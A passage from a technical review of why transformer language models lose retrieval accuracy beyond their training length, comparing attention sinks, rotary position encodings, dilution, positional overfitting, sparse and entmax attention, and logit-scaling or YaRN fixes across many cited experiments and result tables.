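| Design | 1B, 4K | 1B, 8K | 1B, 16K | 3B, 4K | 3B, 8K | 3B, 16K |
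|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Fast rotation | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Half rotation | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| RoPE-ID with scaled logits | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

The averages are modest even at 4K because models this small do well only on the easier tasks. The 1B RoPE model scores 100 on the simplest retrieval task but 2.4 on one of the harder tasks with several keys.

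RoPE-ID matches YaRN only when it also uses YaRN's temperature scaling, which multiplies the logits. Without the scaling, it scores about half as high at 16K. Keeping the clusters apart therefore solves only part of the problem, and Wertheimer and colleagues attribute the rest to the growing softmax denominator. On LongBench, a set of more realistic long-document tasks, RoPE-ID with temperature scaling beat YaRN at 16K in the 1B model (15.8 against 14.1) but trailed it in the 3B model (17.9 against 19.6).

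When the slowest pair made one turn in training instead of two, the 1B model's score at 16K fell from 30.8 to 16.1. One turn already covers every angle, so the result suggests that seeing every angle in training is not enough. Wertheimer and colleagues attribute the drop to the keys remaining partly aligned after one turn, which lets the clusters continue to spread on longer inputs.

Rotating only an eighth of the numbers should keep the clusters best separated, but the model that did this scored 2.2 at 16K, while one that rotated a quarter scored 36.4. They suspect that a model with too few fast pairs learns to track position using slow changes in its vectors, and that those changes don't carry over to longer inputs.

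RoPE-ID is still an indirect test of the sink. Changing the rotation speeds also removes most of the unfamiliar angles, so RoPE-ID could succeed for that reason even if the sink played no part. The results reported from repeating the measurements on the new models show that the clusters stayed stable and separate, but they don't include the sink's share of attention.

### Losing the sink without rotation

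The small NoPE model in the first table has no rotation to disturb its clusters, yet its sink disappears too, so rotation cannot be the only cause of sink loss. Hu and colleagues also find that a NoPE model loses retrieval accuracy beyond its training length.

Dong and colleagues looked for the cause in what they call positional vectors. They ran 32,000 texts of equal length through a model and averaged the internal vectors at each position over all the texts. The average keeps what depends only on position, and subtracting it from a vector leaves the content. Even NoPE models have distinct positional vectors. After the first layer, only the first few tokens have distinct ones, and later layers pass the positional information on to the rest of the text.

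Versions of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, were trained further on 2,048-token inputs with different position encodings. In the NoPE (no position encoding) version, removing the positional vectors of the first four tokens from the attention step raised perplexity from 7.56 to above 1,000, while removing those of tokens 4 to 256 raised it only to 13.36. Removing positional vectors from the queries and keys eliminated most of the attention on the first tokens. This concentration of attention evidently depends on positional vectors, and past the training length these vectors are unlike any in training. In Llama 3 at twice the training length, their similarity to the trained ones was 0.30.

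However, that similarity is a poor predictor of how badly a model fails. Yi-9B had the lowest similarity, 0.24, and a perplexity of 103, while the NoPE model trained from scratch had the highest, 0.71, and a perplexity of 351.

The most informative of their models is a NoPE version in which each query can attend only to the last 512 tokens. Its perplexity on books rose from 12.9 at 2,048 tokens to 714 at 4,096. The failure involved no dilution, because the attention rows were no longer than in training, and no new angles, because NoPE doesn't use rotations. The model also didn't lose any attention to the first token, because a query at position 3,000 can't see that token, and neither could a query at position 1,000 in training.

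In TinyLlama with a 512-token attention window, positions past 2,048 get positional vectors that never occurred in training. Each layer carries positional information at most 512 tokens further, so the model's 22 layers can carry it about 11,000 tokens. With an 80-token window, the information reaches at most 1,760 tokens, all later positions share one vector, and perplexity stayed stable on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Perplexity also stayed stable in a version with a 512-token window and RoPE, where no query attends to a key more than 512 tokens away.

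In an ordinary RoPE model with full attention, longer attention rows, new rotation angles, new positional vectors and a shrinking sink all appear just past the training length, so observing such a model can't show which of them causes its errors. The sink might fail first and let irrelevant text into the later layers, or it might fail because earlier layers have already gone wrong. Models that never had a sink offer further evidence, because losing one can't be the cause of their errors.

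### Models built without a sink

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads with nothing to retrieve an alternative to the sink. The softmax stays as it was, but the model multiplies each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. (That the first figure equals Llama 3's is a coincidence.)

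To test such models on longer inputs, the team at Alibaba's Qwen group trained a gated and an ordinary model further on 32K inputs, then extended both to 128K with YaRN. Before the extension, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER at 32K and the ordinary one scored 79.5. Afterward, the gated model scored 72.9 at 32K and 58.8 at 128K, while the ordinary one scored 37.9 and 31.7.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a sink can't adapt when YaRN changes the rotation speeds without retraining, and that gates are more robust because they don't depend on the attention pattern. They say they have no rigorous theory of how sinks affect longer inputs. The comparison fits the idea that sinks are fragile, but beyond 32K it covers only models extended with YaRN, because they did not report scores for the unextended models at those lengths. The gate also improved the model at ordinary lengths, so removing the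 sink may not explain the whole advantage.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, found that in a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters, less than 5% of the energy in the attention output passed through the gate. The pattern that the sink leaves across token positions kept 74% of its relative strength, while other patterns kept 94.5%. Their texts were 512 tokens long, so the result explains the missing sink but is not evidence about extrapolation.

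Removing the sink does not always improve a model. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced the softmax with a function that gives zero weight to every key with a negative logit and lets a row add up to less than one:

$$a_j = \frac{\max(e^{x_j} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_{i} |e^{x_i} - 1|}$$

where $x_j$ is the logit of key $j$. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 63% of heads had a sink in an ordinary model with 340 million parameters, and none did in the softpick version. The two models did about equally well on standard benchmarks. At 1.8 billion parameters the softpick version again had no sinks, but it did worse than the ordinary model on every benchmark, scoring 43.5% against 49.4% on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Softpick also offers no obvious protection past the training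 length. The models use ordinary RoPE, and the function gives weight to any key with a positive logit, including a distant one that rotation has made positive by accident.

The more drastic design in *Screening Is Enough* (Nakanishi, 2026) does extrapolate. It scales queries and keys to length 1, so their similarity lies between −1 and 1, and gives a key zero relevance unless its similarity passes a learned threshold. The relevance of one key doesn't depend on the others, and a query can reject all of them. Of 12 attention mechanisms trained in the same 353-million-parameter transformer on 4,096-token inputs, only this one kept both low perplexity and reliable retrieval beyond the training length. Several of the other 11 also relax the rule that weights add up to one. According to Nakanishi's ablations, RoPE alone doesn't explain why the others failed so abruptly. But screening removes both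 the sink and the competition between keys, so its success can't be attributed to either change alone.

*Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports better extrapolation with another replacement for the softmax. Half of the heads it shows from a GPT-2-sized model have no sink.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested four models of about one million parameters each and found little connection between the sink's share of attention and a model's preference for early or late evidence. Gating did not have its published effect at that size. The question matters in practice because Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, combines gated attention with no position encoding and a context window of one million tokens. Moonshot published benchmark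 scores at that length, but Rizwan and colleagues found no measurement of the model's sink at that length.

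## Controlled training: the same model with different position encodings and attention designs

The possible causes of drift appear together past the training length, so researchers separate them by training several models that differ in only one part. Hu and colleagues trained seven such transformers. Each had 345 million parameters and learned from about 30 billion tokens in inputs of 8,192 tokens. They planted facts and a question about them in 5% of the inputs so that even models this small would learn to retrieve.

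Four of the models share an attention design called HiLS and differ in position encoding, using RoPE, HoPE, NoPE or a T5-style distance bias. The other three combine HoPE with full attention, Native Sparse Attention (NSA) or DashAttention. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced HiLS. Some of the researchers who designed HiLS also worked on this comparison, so it is not fully independent.

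HiLS divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens and scores every block against the current query. The query attends only to the 32 highest-scoring blocks and a window of about 512 recent tokens. This is roughly 2,500 tokens in total, whether the input has 8,000 or 500,000. NSA has a similar fixed budget. DashAttention lets the number of blocks vary and can admit more as the text grows.

### The same final tokens at every length

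Hu and colleagues measured drift on 100 passages, cut so that inputs of every length end with the same 8,192 tokens and longer ones add only earlier text. For each of the last 16 tokens, they compared the entropy of each head's attention row with its entropy on the 8K input. They averaged the absolute differences, so a head that sharpened can't cancel one that flattened, as could happen in the GALI test.

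They measured accuracy on three RULER tasks: finding one planted fact, finding two among several similar ones, and tracing a chain of variable assignments. Each task had 100 examples per length. An answer counted as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three tasks and entropy drift in nats.

| Model | Accuracy at 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | 512K | Drift at 16K | Drift at 64K |
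|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS, HoPE | 88 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 81 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| HiLS, T5 bias | 92 | 88 | 82 | 65 | 63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| HiLS, NoPE | 89 | 67 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.45 |
| HiLS, RoPE | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.37 | 1.73 |
| Full attention, HoPE | 84 | 69 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| NSA, HoPE | 60 | 29 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 57 | 34 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.38 |

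### RoPE drifts even with a fixed number of keys

HiLS with RoPE has the largest drift at 16K, 2.37 nats, although its queries attend to no more tokens there than at 8K. HiLS with HoPE has the same budget and the same number of blocks to choose from but drifts by 0.10 nats, so the number of keys alone can't explain the drift.

The two models differ in their slow rotary pairs. Each head has 32 pairs, and with a base of 10,000, seven of them don't complete a turn within 8,192 tokens, so longer inputs rotate those seven to angles they didn't reach in training. Hu and colleagues' version of HoPE keeps only the 23 pairs that complete a turn within 4,096 tokens, so every rotating pair completes at least two turns in training. Wertheimer and colleagues had already set the same minimum for RoPE-ID.

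The drift with RoPE also doesn't match the pattern expected from dilution. Dilution grows with every doubling of the input, but this drift falls from 2.37 nats at 16K to 1.67 at 32K and then stays near that level. These are absolute changes, so they don't show whether the attention rows flattened or sharpened.

An eighth model, full attention with RoPE, had an average accuracy of 80 at 8K and 0 at 16K. Limiting the number of keys didn't help RoPE at 16K, since HiLS with RoPE also scored 0. Without the new angles, full attention scored 69 at 16K and 28 at 32K. Of these four models, only the one that both limited the keys and removed the new angles kept its accuracy beyond 32K. Slowing the rotation with YaRN also restores much of the retrieval that the RoPE models lost, without retraining.

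How abruptly RoPE fails depends on other parts of the design. HiLS adjusts each query with a small added matrix before scoring the blocks. Hu, Wei and colleagues also trained a RoPE version without that matrix, and it still found the single planted fact 39% of the time at 16K.

### Full attention flattens even with familiar angles

Full attention with HoPE has the opposite problem. None of its rotary pairs reaches an angle that it hadn't already reached in training, yet the entropy of its attention changes by an average of 2.64 nats in absolute value at 64K. Average entropy rises from 4.44 to 7.07 nats. This net increase of 2.63 nats almost equals the average absolute change, so nearly all the heads must have flattened.

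A row that spreads its attention equally over about 85 keys has an entropy of 4.44 nats, and one that spreads it over about 1,180 keys has 7.07 nats. The input grew eightfold, while this effective number of keys grew fourteenfold. If the pattern at 8K had only stretched, with each key's weight split equally among eight keys, entropy would have risen by $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats instead of 2.63.

The excess rise in entropy doesn't require a second cause. When one key's logit is 8 higher than all the others, the row's entropy rises by 3.60 nats, from 7.19 at 8,192 keys to 10.79 at 65,536. The leading key's weight falls from 0.27 to 0.04, so entropy rises both because there are more background keys and because together they hold a larger share of the weight. The measured rise of 2.64 nats lies between pure stretching and this example.

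Even with HoPE, distances beyond 8,191 tokens can combine the angles of different pairs in ways that didn't occur in training, although each pair's angle did. Stronger evidence for dilution is that multiplying the logits by a slowly growing factor, with the angles unchanged, halves the drift and restores much of the retrieval.

### Stable entropy on the wrong blocks

NSA is the exception to a simple link between drift and failure. Its entropy changes by only 0.31 nats at 64K, not much more than that of HiLS with HoPE, but its accuracy drops by half at 16K. Entropy can stay the same even when attention moves to the wrong text.

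Hu and colleagues therefore counted how often each model ranked a block containing the planted evidence first, or in the top eight, in at least one layer and one group of heads that share a ranking. These are the percentages for finding a single fact.

| Model | First at 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | Top eight at 8K | Top eight at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS, HoPE | 97 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
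| HiLS, NoPE | 97 | 94 | 91 | 74 | 97 | 96 |
| HiLS, RoPE | 97 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 97 | 18 |
| NSA, HoPE | 29 | 26 | 6 | 10 | 84 | 34 |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 38 | 22 | 6 | 1 | 90 | 14 |

NSA ranked the right block first in 29% of cases at 8K and in 10% at 64K. This criterion is generous because one success in any layer counts. The models have 16 layers, and the 16 query heads in each share two sets of keys, which suggests 32 rankings per query. If those rankings were random and independent, at least one would put the right block first about 22% of the time at 8K, and at least one would put it in the top eight about 88% of the time. NSA scored 29% and 84%, so its selector may already have been weak at 8K.

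A weak selector does little harm at 8K, where the budget of about 2,000 tokens covers a quarter of the text. At 64K, the same budget covers only 3%. A fixed budget keeps entropy steady as the text grows, but the selector has to be right far more often. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (2025) reports that another block-based design, trained on 4K inputs, did best at 32 million tokens when it could select only eight blocks in training.

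NSA probably misranks blocks because of how it summarizes them. Hu, Wei and colleagues note that NSA and DashAttention represent a block by the average of its keys, so a block's score is the average of its logits. Under full attention, however, the attention a block receives depends on the sum of the exponentials of its logits. Suppose the block with the needle has one key with a logit of 6 and 63 keys at 0, while another block has 64 keys at 1. The averages are 0.09 and 1, so the second block scores higher. The sums of exponentials are 466 and 174, so full attention would favour the first.

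HiLS adds a landmark token to the end of each block. The landmark's query computes a weighted average of the block's keys, and the block's score includes a correction for how many keys contribute to that average. The score also sets how much attention the block gets, so ordinary next-token training improves the ranking of blocks. When Hu, Wei and colleagues put plain averages back into HiLS and changed nothing else, accuracy on the single-fact task at 128K fell from 99% to 55%, and accuracy on the task with several facts fell from 95% to 3%.

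Selecting blocks by exact attention scores does not prevent accuracy from falling with length either. One baseline from Hu, Wei and colleagues computes full attention and keeps the blocks that receive the most of it. It found the single fact 98% of the time at 32K and 46% at 128K. As the text grows, the number of wrong blocks rises from about 120 to about 2,000, which gives more chances for one to outscore the right block. The researchers suggest that small weights on irrelevant tokens add up, but a block has 64 tokens at any length, so this does not raise any single wrong block's score.

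Ranking explains NSA's failure better than it explains the differences among the HiLS models, some of which ranked the evidence highly but still failed to use it. On the variable-tracking task, HiLS with the T5 bias ranked the evidence first more often at 32K than at 8K (48% against 35%), yet its accuracy fell from 81% to 59%. On the several-facts task at 32K, HiLS with NoPE had 97.5% of the evidence in its top eight but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

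### Models without position encoding overfit to position

HiLS with NoPE has no rotation angles that could cause errors, and it attends to a fixed number of keys. Its score still drops from 89% at 8K to 22% at 32K. Hu and colleagues looked for the cause with position probes, small networks trained to predict a token's position from a layer's internal vectors. Guessing the same position every time gives an average error of 2,016 tokens. The probes reduced that error by 47% in the NoPE model, 37% in the T5 model and 15% in the HoPE model, so absolute position was easiest to recover from the model with no position encoding.

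They then compared two checkpoints of the NoPE model.

| Training steps | Reduction in probe error | Accuracy at 8K | Accuracy at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 82.3 | 42.0 |
| 30,000 | 47.5% | 88.7 | 1.0 |

Further training improved the model at its training length, but the model lost an ability it had at 128K, even though the number of keys at 128K is the same for both checkpoints. Hu and colleagues call this positional overfitting, meaning that the model comes to rely on position patterns that hold only within the training length. Over the same steps, the HoPE model's probe result rose only from 14.3% to 14.9%.

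They also fitted probes on positions up to 8K and applied them unchanged to 32K inputs. In the middle layers of the NoPE model, the probes' error stayed low up to roughly 16K and then grew, and retrieval collapsed at the same point. But the T5 model's probes behaved the same way and that model still scored 82% at 32K, so a failing probe is weak evidence that retrieval will fail.

Among the three HiLS models with probes, those with more readable position also have more entropy drift and worse ranking at 64K. The order is NoPE, T5 and HoPE on all three measures. Three models are very weak evidence, since two unrelated quantities would line up in the predicted order one time in six. The three also don't include the RoPE model, which fails soonest.

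### Attention that flattens past 1,024 tokens

Earlier work at Nvidia found the same failure in the attention weights themselves. *SWAN-GPT* (Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues, 2025) trained a NoPE model on 1,024-token sequences and examined its sixth layer on longer sequences. They shuffled the tokens so that grammar and topic couldn't affect the result, and averaged the weights over all heads.

With 512 or 1,024 tokens, the last query attended most to the nearest tokens and less to those further back. With 1,536 tokens, it attended almost evenly to the preceding 256. Dilution can't produce this change, because adding keys while the logits stay fixed shrinks all existing weights by the same factor and preserves their ratios. The flatter pattern therefore means that the logits changed, and in a NoPE model they can change only through the vectors that earlier layers supply.

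Position probes for this model worked up to token 1,024 and failed beyond it. Probes fitted on different stretches of the text all failed at the same place.

SWAN, Puvvada and colleagues' own design, alternates one global layer, which attends to the whole text without position encoding, with three layers that use RoPE and attend only to the last 512 tokens. Distances in these three layers never exceed 511, so longer texts introduce no new rotation angles there. These layers also supply local word order, so the global layers have less need to infer positions. The probes found little positional information in the global layers, where attention declined with distance in the same way at 512, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens.

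In a test of finding one fact with 500-million-parameter models, the ordinary RoPE and NoPE models scored 0.985 and 1.000 at the training length, but both scored 0.000 at twice that length. SWAN scored 0.983 at 2K, 0.820 at 4K and 0.171 at 8K. Multiplying the logits by a factor that grows with length raised its 8K score to 0.957, which is consistent with the later decline coming from dilution in the global layers.

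The arrangement of the layers matters as well as their number. With that scaling, the interleaved model scored 0.998 at 4K, while models with the same layers scored 0.564 when all the global layers came last and 0.113 when they all came first. Local information about order evidently has to reach the global layers and then pass through more layers.

### Absolute positions memorize, relative positions transfer

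A NoPE model that learns to track absolute position has the same weakness as learned absolute position encodings. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) studies why such models fail, using a single attention head that must copy the token $K$ places before the last one. The head was trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 48.

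With $K = 1$, a head with RoPE kept 83% accuracy at 48 tokens. A head with learned absolute positions had perfect accuracy up to 16 tokens but only about 7% beyond that, where guessing would give 5%. The vectors for later positions are never trained, so they keep their random starting values, or shrink to zero if training includes weight decay. The head learns to attend to particular positions inside the trained range and keeps attending to them when the correct token is elsewhere. Interpolating the table of position vectors, reusing the last vector and rescaling the indices all left accuracy at chance.

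The RoPE head solved the task with a direction shared by all its keys. Its queries shared the same direction, rotated by the angle that corresponds to $K$ tokens. Averaged over content, the logit of a key $m$ tokens back is then proportional to

$$\sum_i p_i \cos\big((m-K)\,\theta_i\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the rotation speed of pair $i$ and $p_i$ is the fraction of the shared direction's squared length in that pair. At $m = K$ every cosine is 1, so no other distance can score higher. For $K = 3$, the shared direction held about 80% of the keys' squared length, against 1.6% for vectors with no common direction. This resembles the tight clusters of keys and queries that Wertheimer and colleagues found in full-size models.

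The formula does not depend on sequence length, so the head attends the same distance back at 48 tokens as at 16. Its attention weight on the correct token still falls, because more keys compete with it. The reciprocal of that weight rises almost linearly with length. For $K = 3$, the fitted line gives a weight of about 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.69 at 48.

Singh and colleagues also explain the decline of large RoPE models as dilution. But by their own result, the preferred distance stays the same only if none of the newly available distances scores higher. A relative encoding guarantees that old distances keep their logits, but it doesn't keep the logits at new distances low. HiLS with RoPE failed at 16K with a fixed budget of keys, which fits a new distance scoring higher better than it fits dilution.

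The study also compared distance biases. ALiBi solved the task for $K = 1$ but scored only 11% to 13% for $K = 2$, because a penalty that always grows with distance can't favour the second-nearest token over the nearest. A learned T5-style bias could pick out either token, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 44% as sequences got longer, because all distant keys share one bias value and the penalty stops growing. These tests used toy sequences of at most 48 tokens. A larger model with two layers and four heads showed the same contrast between RoPE and absolute positions on a similar task.

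### Replacing the softmax with one that gives exact zeros

Limiting the number of blocks is one way to stop distant keys from taking attention. Another is to change the function that turns logits into weights. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used α-entmax, which gives a key exactly zero weight if its logit falls below a threshold:

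$$a_j = \max\big((\alpha-1)\,s_j - \tau,\; 0\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the row sum to one. Larger values of $\alpha$ give more zeros, and the function approaches the softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

The four-key row with logits 2, 1, 0 and 1 had softmax weights of 0.534, 0.197, 0.072 and 0.197. Entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ gives 0.740, 0.130, 0 and 0.130. Adding a thousand keys with a logit of 0 lowers the first key's softmax weight to 0.007 but leaves the entmax weights unchanged, because the new keys are below the threshold. With $\alpha = 1.5$, a key whose logit is 2 above all others gets all the attention weight at any length.

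Entmax can therefore resist dilution, but a new key whose logit is above the threshold still takes attention. The largest logits among random keys also tend to rise as the number of keys grows, which can push the threshold up and cut off keys that the model needs.

Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 420 million parameters on 2,048-token inputs. Half of the heads used ALiBi and half had no position encoding, so none used rotation angles. "Scaled softmax" is Nakanishi's length-dependent scaling. In "adaptive entmax", each head also learns to scale its logits, adjusting the scale for each query. The retrieval columns give the percentage of planted facts found, and the last column gives perplexity on scientific papers.

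| Function | Retrieval at 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | Perplexity at 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4 | 94.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 12.71 |
| Scaled softmax | 99.8 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 12.31 |
| Entmax | 99.8 | 89.0 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 10.07 |
| Adaptive entmax | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 10.01 |

Plain entmax did no better than softmax at finding a fact in 16K tokens, so exact zeros alone don't preserve retrieval. Plain entmax did achieve almost all of the improvement in perplexity. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens depend little on one distant fact, so a model can predict text well and still fail to find a particular sentence. On a harder version of the retrieval task, even adaptive entmax scored only 25.4% at 8K.

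DashAttention applies the same function to blocks. Its attention drifts by 1.38 nats at 64K, compared with 0.20 for HiLS with HoPE, which shows that a threshold still lets attention spread if the number of blocks isn't capped.

### From 345 million to 7 billion parameters

Most of these results come from small models, and the comparison by Hu and colleagues has few examples and apparently one training run per design. The two papers on HiLS report 68% and 44% for HiLS with NoPE on finding a single fact at 32K, although they used nominally the same design and training recipe, so smaller gaps between designs deserve little weight.

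Hu, Wei and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. They replaced its full-attention layers with HiLS and trained it on another 50 billion tokens in 8K-token inputs. The table gives RULER scores by length and the overall LongBench score.

| Position encoding | RULER at 8K | 16K | 64K | 128K | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
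| HoPE | 99.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 33.2 |
| RoPE | 98.7 | 50.7 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 30.0 |
| NoPE | 99.7 | 73.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 33.2 |

The three versions rank in the same order at 16K as the small models did, and again only HoPE succeeds at longer lengths. RoPE fails less abruptly here, possibly because three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a short window. All three versions also started from a model already trained with RoPE, so the NoPE version didn't learn to work without it from scratch. Nobody has published entropy or block rankings for these larger models. The HoPE and NoPE versions tie on LongBench, although they differ by almost 95 points on RULER at 128K.

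## Intervention: what changing a trained model's attention restores

Models trained with different position encodings differ in every weight, so a performance gap between two of them could come from anything that training changed along with the encoding. Editing the attention inside one trained model avoids this problem because the learned weights stay the same. If the edit restores retrieval, the model had already learned what it needed, and its original attention was preventing it from retrieving. But most edits change more than one thing, which limits what a recovery can prove.

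### Sharpening attention past the training length

The full-attention HoPE model with 345 million parameters has no unfamiliar angles in any single rotary pair, but its attention flattens as the text grows. Hu and colleagues multiplied each of its queries by a factor that depends only on $n$, the number of keys in the query's row:

$$\text{factor}_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le 8192 \\ 1 + \dfrac{\ln n - \ln 8192}{10} & \text{if } n > 8192 \end{cases}$$

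Queries within the training length keep a factor of 1, so the model's behavior there is unchanged. The factor rises to 1.07 at 16K, 1.14 at 32K and 1.28 at 128K. Multiplying a query by this factor scales every logit in its row equally, which widens the gaps between logits without changing any rotation angle.

As with the scaling in early Qwen models, one factor can't suit every key. This factor exactly offsets dilution at any length for a key with a lead of 10. A key with a smaller lead still loses weight, and a key with a larger lead gains some.

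Entropy drift roughly halved, from 0.71 to 0.36 nats at 16K and from 2.64 to 1.31 at 64K. Accuracy changed much more.

| Length | Single fact | With scaling | Several facts | With scaling | Variable tracking | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 99 | 100 | 92 | 98 | 17 | 19 |
| 32K | 75 | 100 | 4 | 97 | 5 | 18 |
| 64K | 1 | 100 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 21 |
| 128K | 0 | 98 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 6 |

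With the multiplier, accuracy on the several-facts task at 32K rises from 4% to 97%. A positive multiplier can't change how the keys in a row are ranked, so the recovery suggests that the queries still matched the right keys but those keys received too little weight. This argument is exact only in the first layer, because changing that layer changes the inputs to later ones. The recovery is the most direct evidence that dilution causes retrieval failures in a trained model.

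Scaling hardly improves variable tracking. The model's score on this task fell from 54% at 8K to 17% at 16K, while its scores on both retrieval tasks were still nearly intact. Scaling raised the 16K score only to 19%. Tracing a chain of assignments takes several dependent lookups, so small errors may compound, but sharper attention doesn't fix most of what goes wrong between 8K and 16K.

Models with similar drift can differ widely in how many facts they find. The scaled model still drifts by 1.31 nats at 64K but finds every fact, while HiLS with NoPE drifts by 1.36 nats at 32K and finds 44% of them.

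### Earlier temperature methods

Multiplying attention logits by a constant greater than one sharpens attention, and is the same as lowering the softmax temperature, the number that divides them. In *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023), Chi, Fan and Rudnicky applied this to the T5 family, whose attention disperses on long inputs. They corrected this drift without further training by choosing temperatures that bring either the largest weight or the entropy back into line with shorter inputs. Results improved on language modelling, retrieval, multi-document question answering and code completion, although on the last two the method sometimes sharpened too much. They also found that layers differ in how flat their attention is, which a single temperature does not account for.

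Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, did the same for a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters and a training length of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity and average attention entropy both started to rise at around 2,400 tokens. Scaling up every attention logit by a fixed factor moved that point to a longer length. The table shows perplexity on books.

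| Change to the NoPE model | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 326.9 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| All logits × 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 513.7 | over 1,000 |
| All logits × 1.5 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 45.3 | 224.1 |
| All logits × 1.8 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 198.8 |
| One factor per head, fitted at 8K | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 721.7 |
| One factor per head, fitted at 18K | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |

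A factor of 1.2 is enough to extend the model to 4K with almost no degradation. The factors needed for greater lengths hurt the model within its training length, because they apply at every position. A factor of 1.8 doubles perplexity at 2K. Wang and colleagues also tried leaving the first 2,048 positions unchanged, as Hu and colleagues later did, but saw no further gain. They suspect that diffuse attention early in the text leaves later tokens with representations that are hard to focus on.

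Giving each of the 704 heads its own factor worked better. Fitting the factors took about 0.03% of the pre-training data and left all other weights frozen, though the data included inputs of the target length. Within a layer, heads with concentrated attention got larger factors. The reverse should hold in the simple case where one key leads and the others are tied, since a smaller factor is enough when the lead is large. Perhaps spreading attention widely is useful in the heads that do it, so the fitting changed them little.

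The same scaling did not work for RoPE. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the logits of a matching RoPE model by factors from 0.8 to 1.4, entropy still rose sharply at about the same length. Sharpening helps models whose rotation angles stay close to those seen in training, and models without rotation angles, so something other than dilution must break the RoPE model first.

### Slowing the rotation

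The remaining factor is rotation speed. Hu and colleagues applied dynamic YaRN to their two RoPE models, one with full attention and one with HiLS, which attends to a fixed number of blocks. They set the scale factor to the input length divided by 8,192 and did not retrain. Without YaRN, both models score 0 on all three tasks at every length from 16K up. With YaRN, they score as follows.

| Model with YaRN | Task | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
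|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Single fact | 100 | 99 | 92 | 74 | 44 |
| Full attention | Several facts | 99 | 93 | 84 | 58 | 39 |
| Full attention | Variable tracking | 42 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| HiLS | Single fact | 100 | 100 | 96 | 81 | 71 |
| HiLS | Several facts | 65 | 65 | 60 | 42 | 27 |
| HiLS | Variable tracking | 53 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

With YaRN, retrieval returns almost completely at 16K, which strongly suggests that the unfamiliar angles caused the collapse there. But YaRN both slows the rotation and sharpens attention, and Hu and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately. Lian did, on RoPE models with 100 million parameters and a training length of 1,024 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the average loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) was 3.61 nats. Slowing the rotation alone lowered it to 3.07, and adding the sharpening lowered it to 3.04. The slower rotation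 therefore accounts for 95% of the gain at that length, which agrees with Wang and colleagues, who could not rescue RoPE by adjusting the temperature.

By 128K, most of the recovery is gone. YaRN slows the rotation of the slowest pairs sixteenfold at that length, so they separate distant positions far less well than in training. HiLS also loses accuracy, although its queries attend to no more tokens than before, so an increase in attended tokens can't be the whole reason. HiLS with HoPE, which never had the problematic angles, still finds 100% of single facts and 88% of several facts at 128K with no edit. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy but not entropy for the YaRN runs, so these runs link rotation speed to retrieval but don't show whether drift plays a part.

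### Changing the distance bias only beyond the training length

Changing the rotation speed affects near and far keys together, whereas Lian's experiments edit a trained model's distance bias only for keys further back than the training length $L$, so the loss within the training length stays the same to within 0.0001 nats. Lian fixed the predictions and decision rules before running any experiments, and based them on the requirement that a bias keep falling quickly enough with distance to prevent dilution.

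| Edit | Bias at a distance $d$ beyond $L$ | Applied to | Models | Change in loss (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
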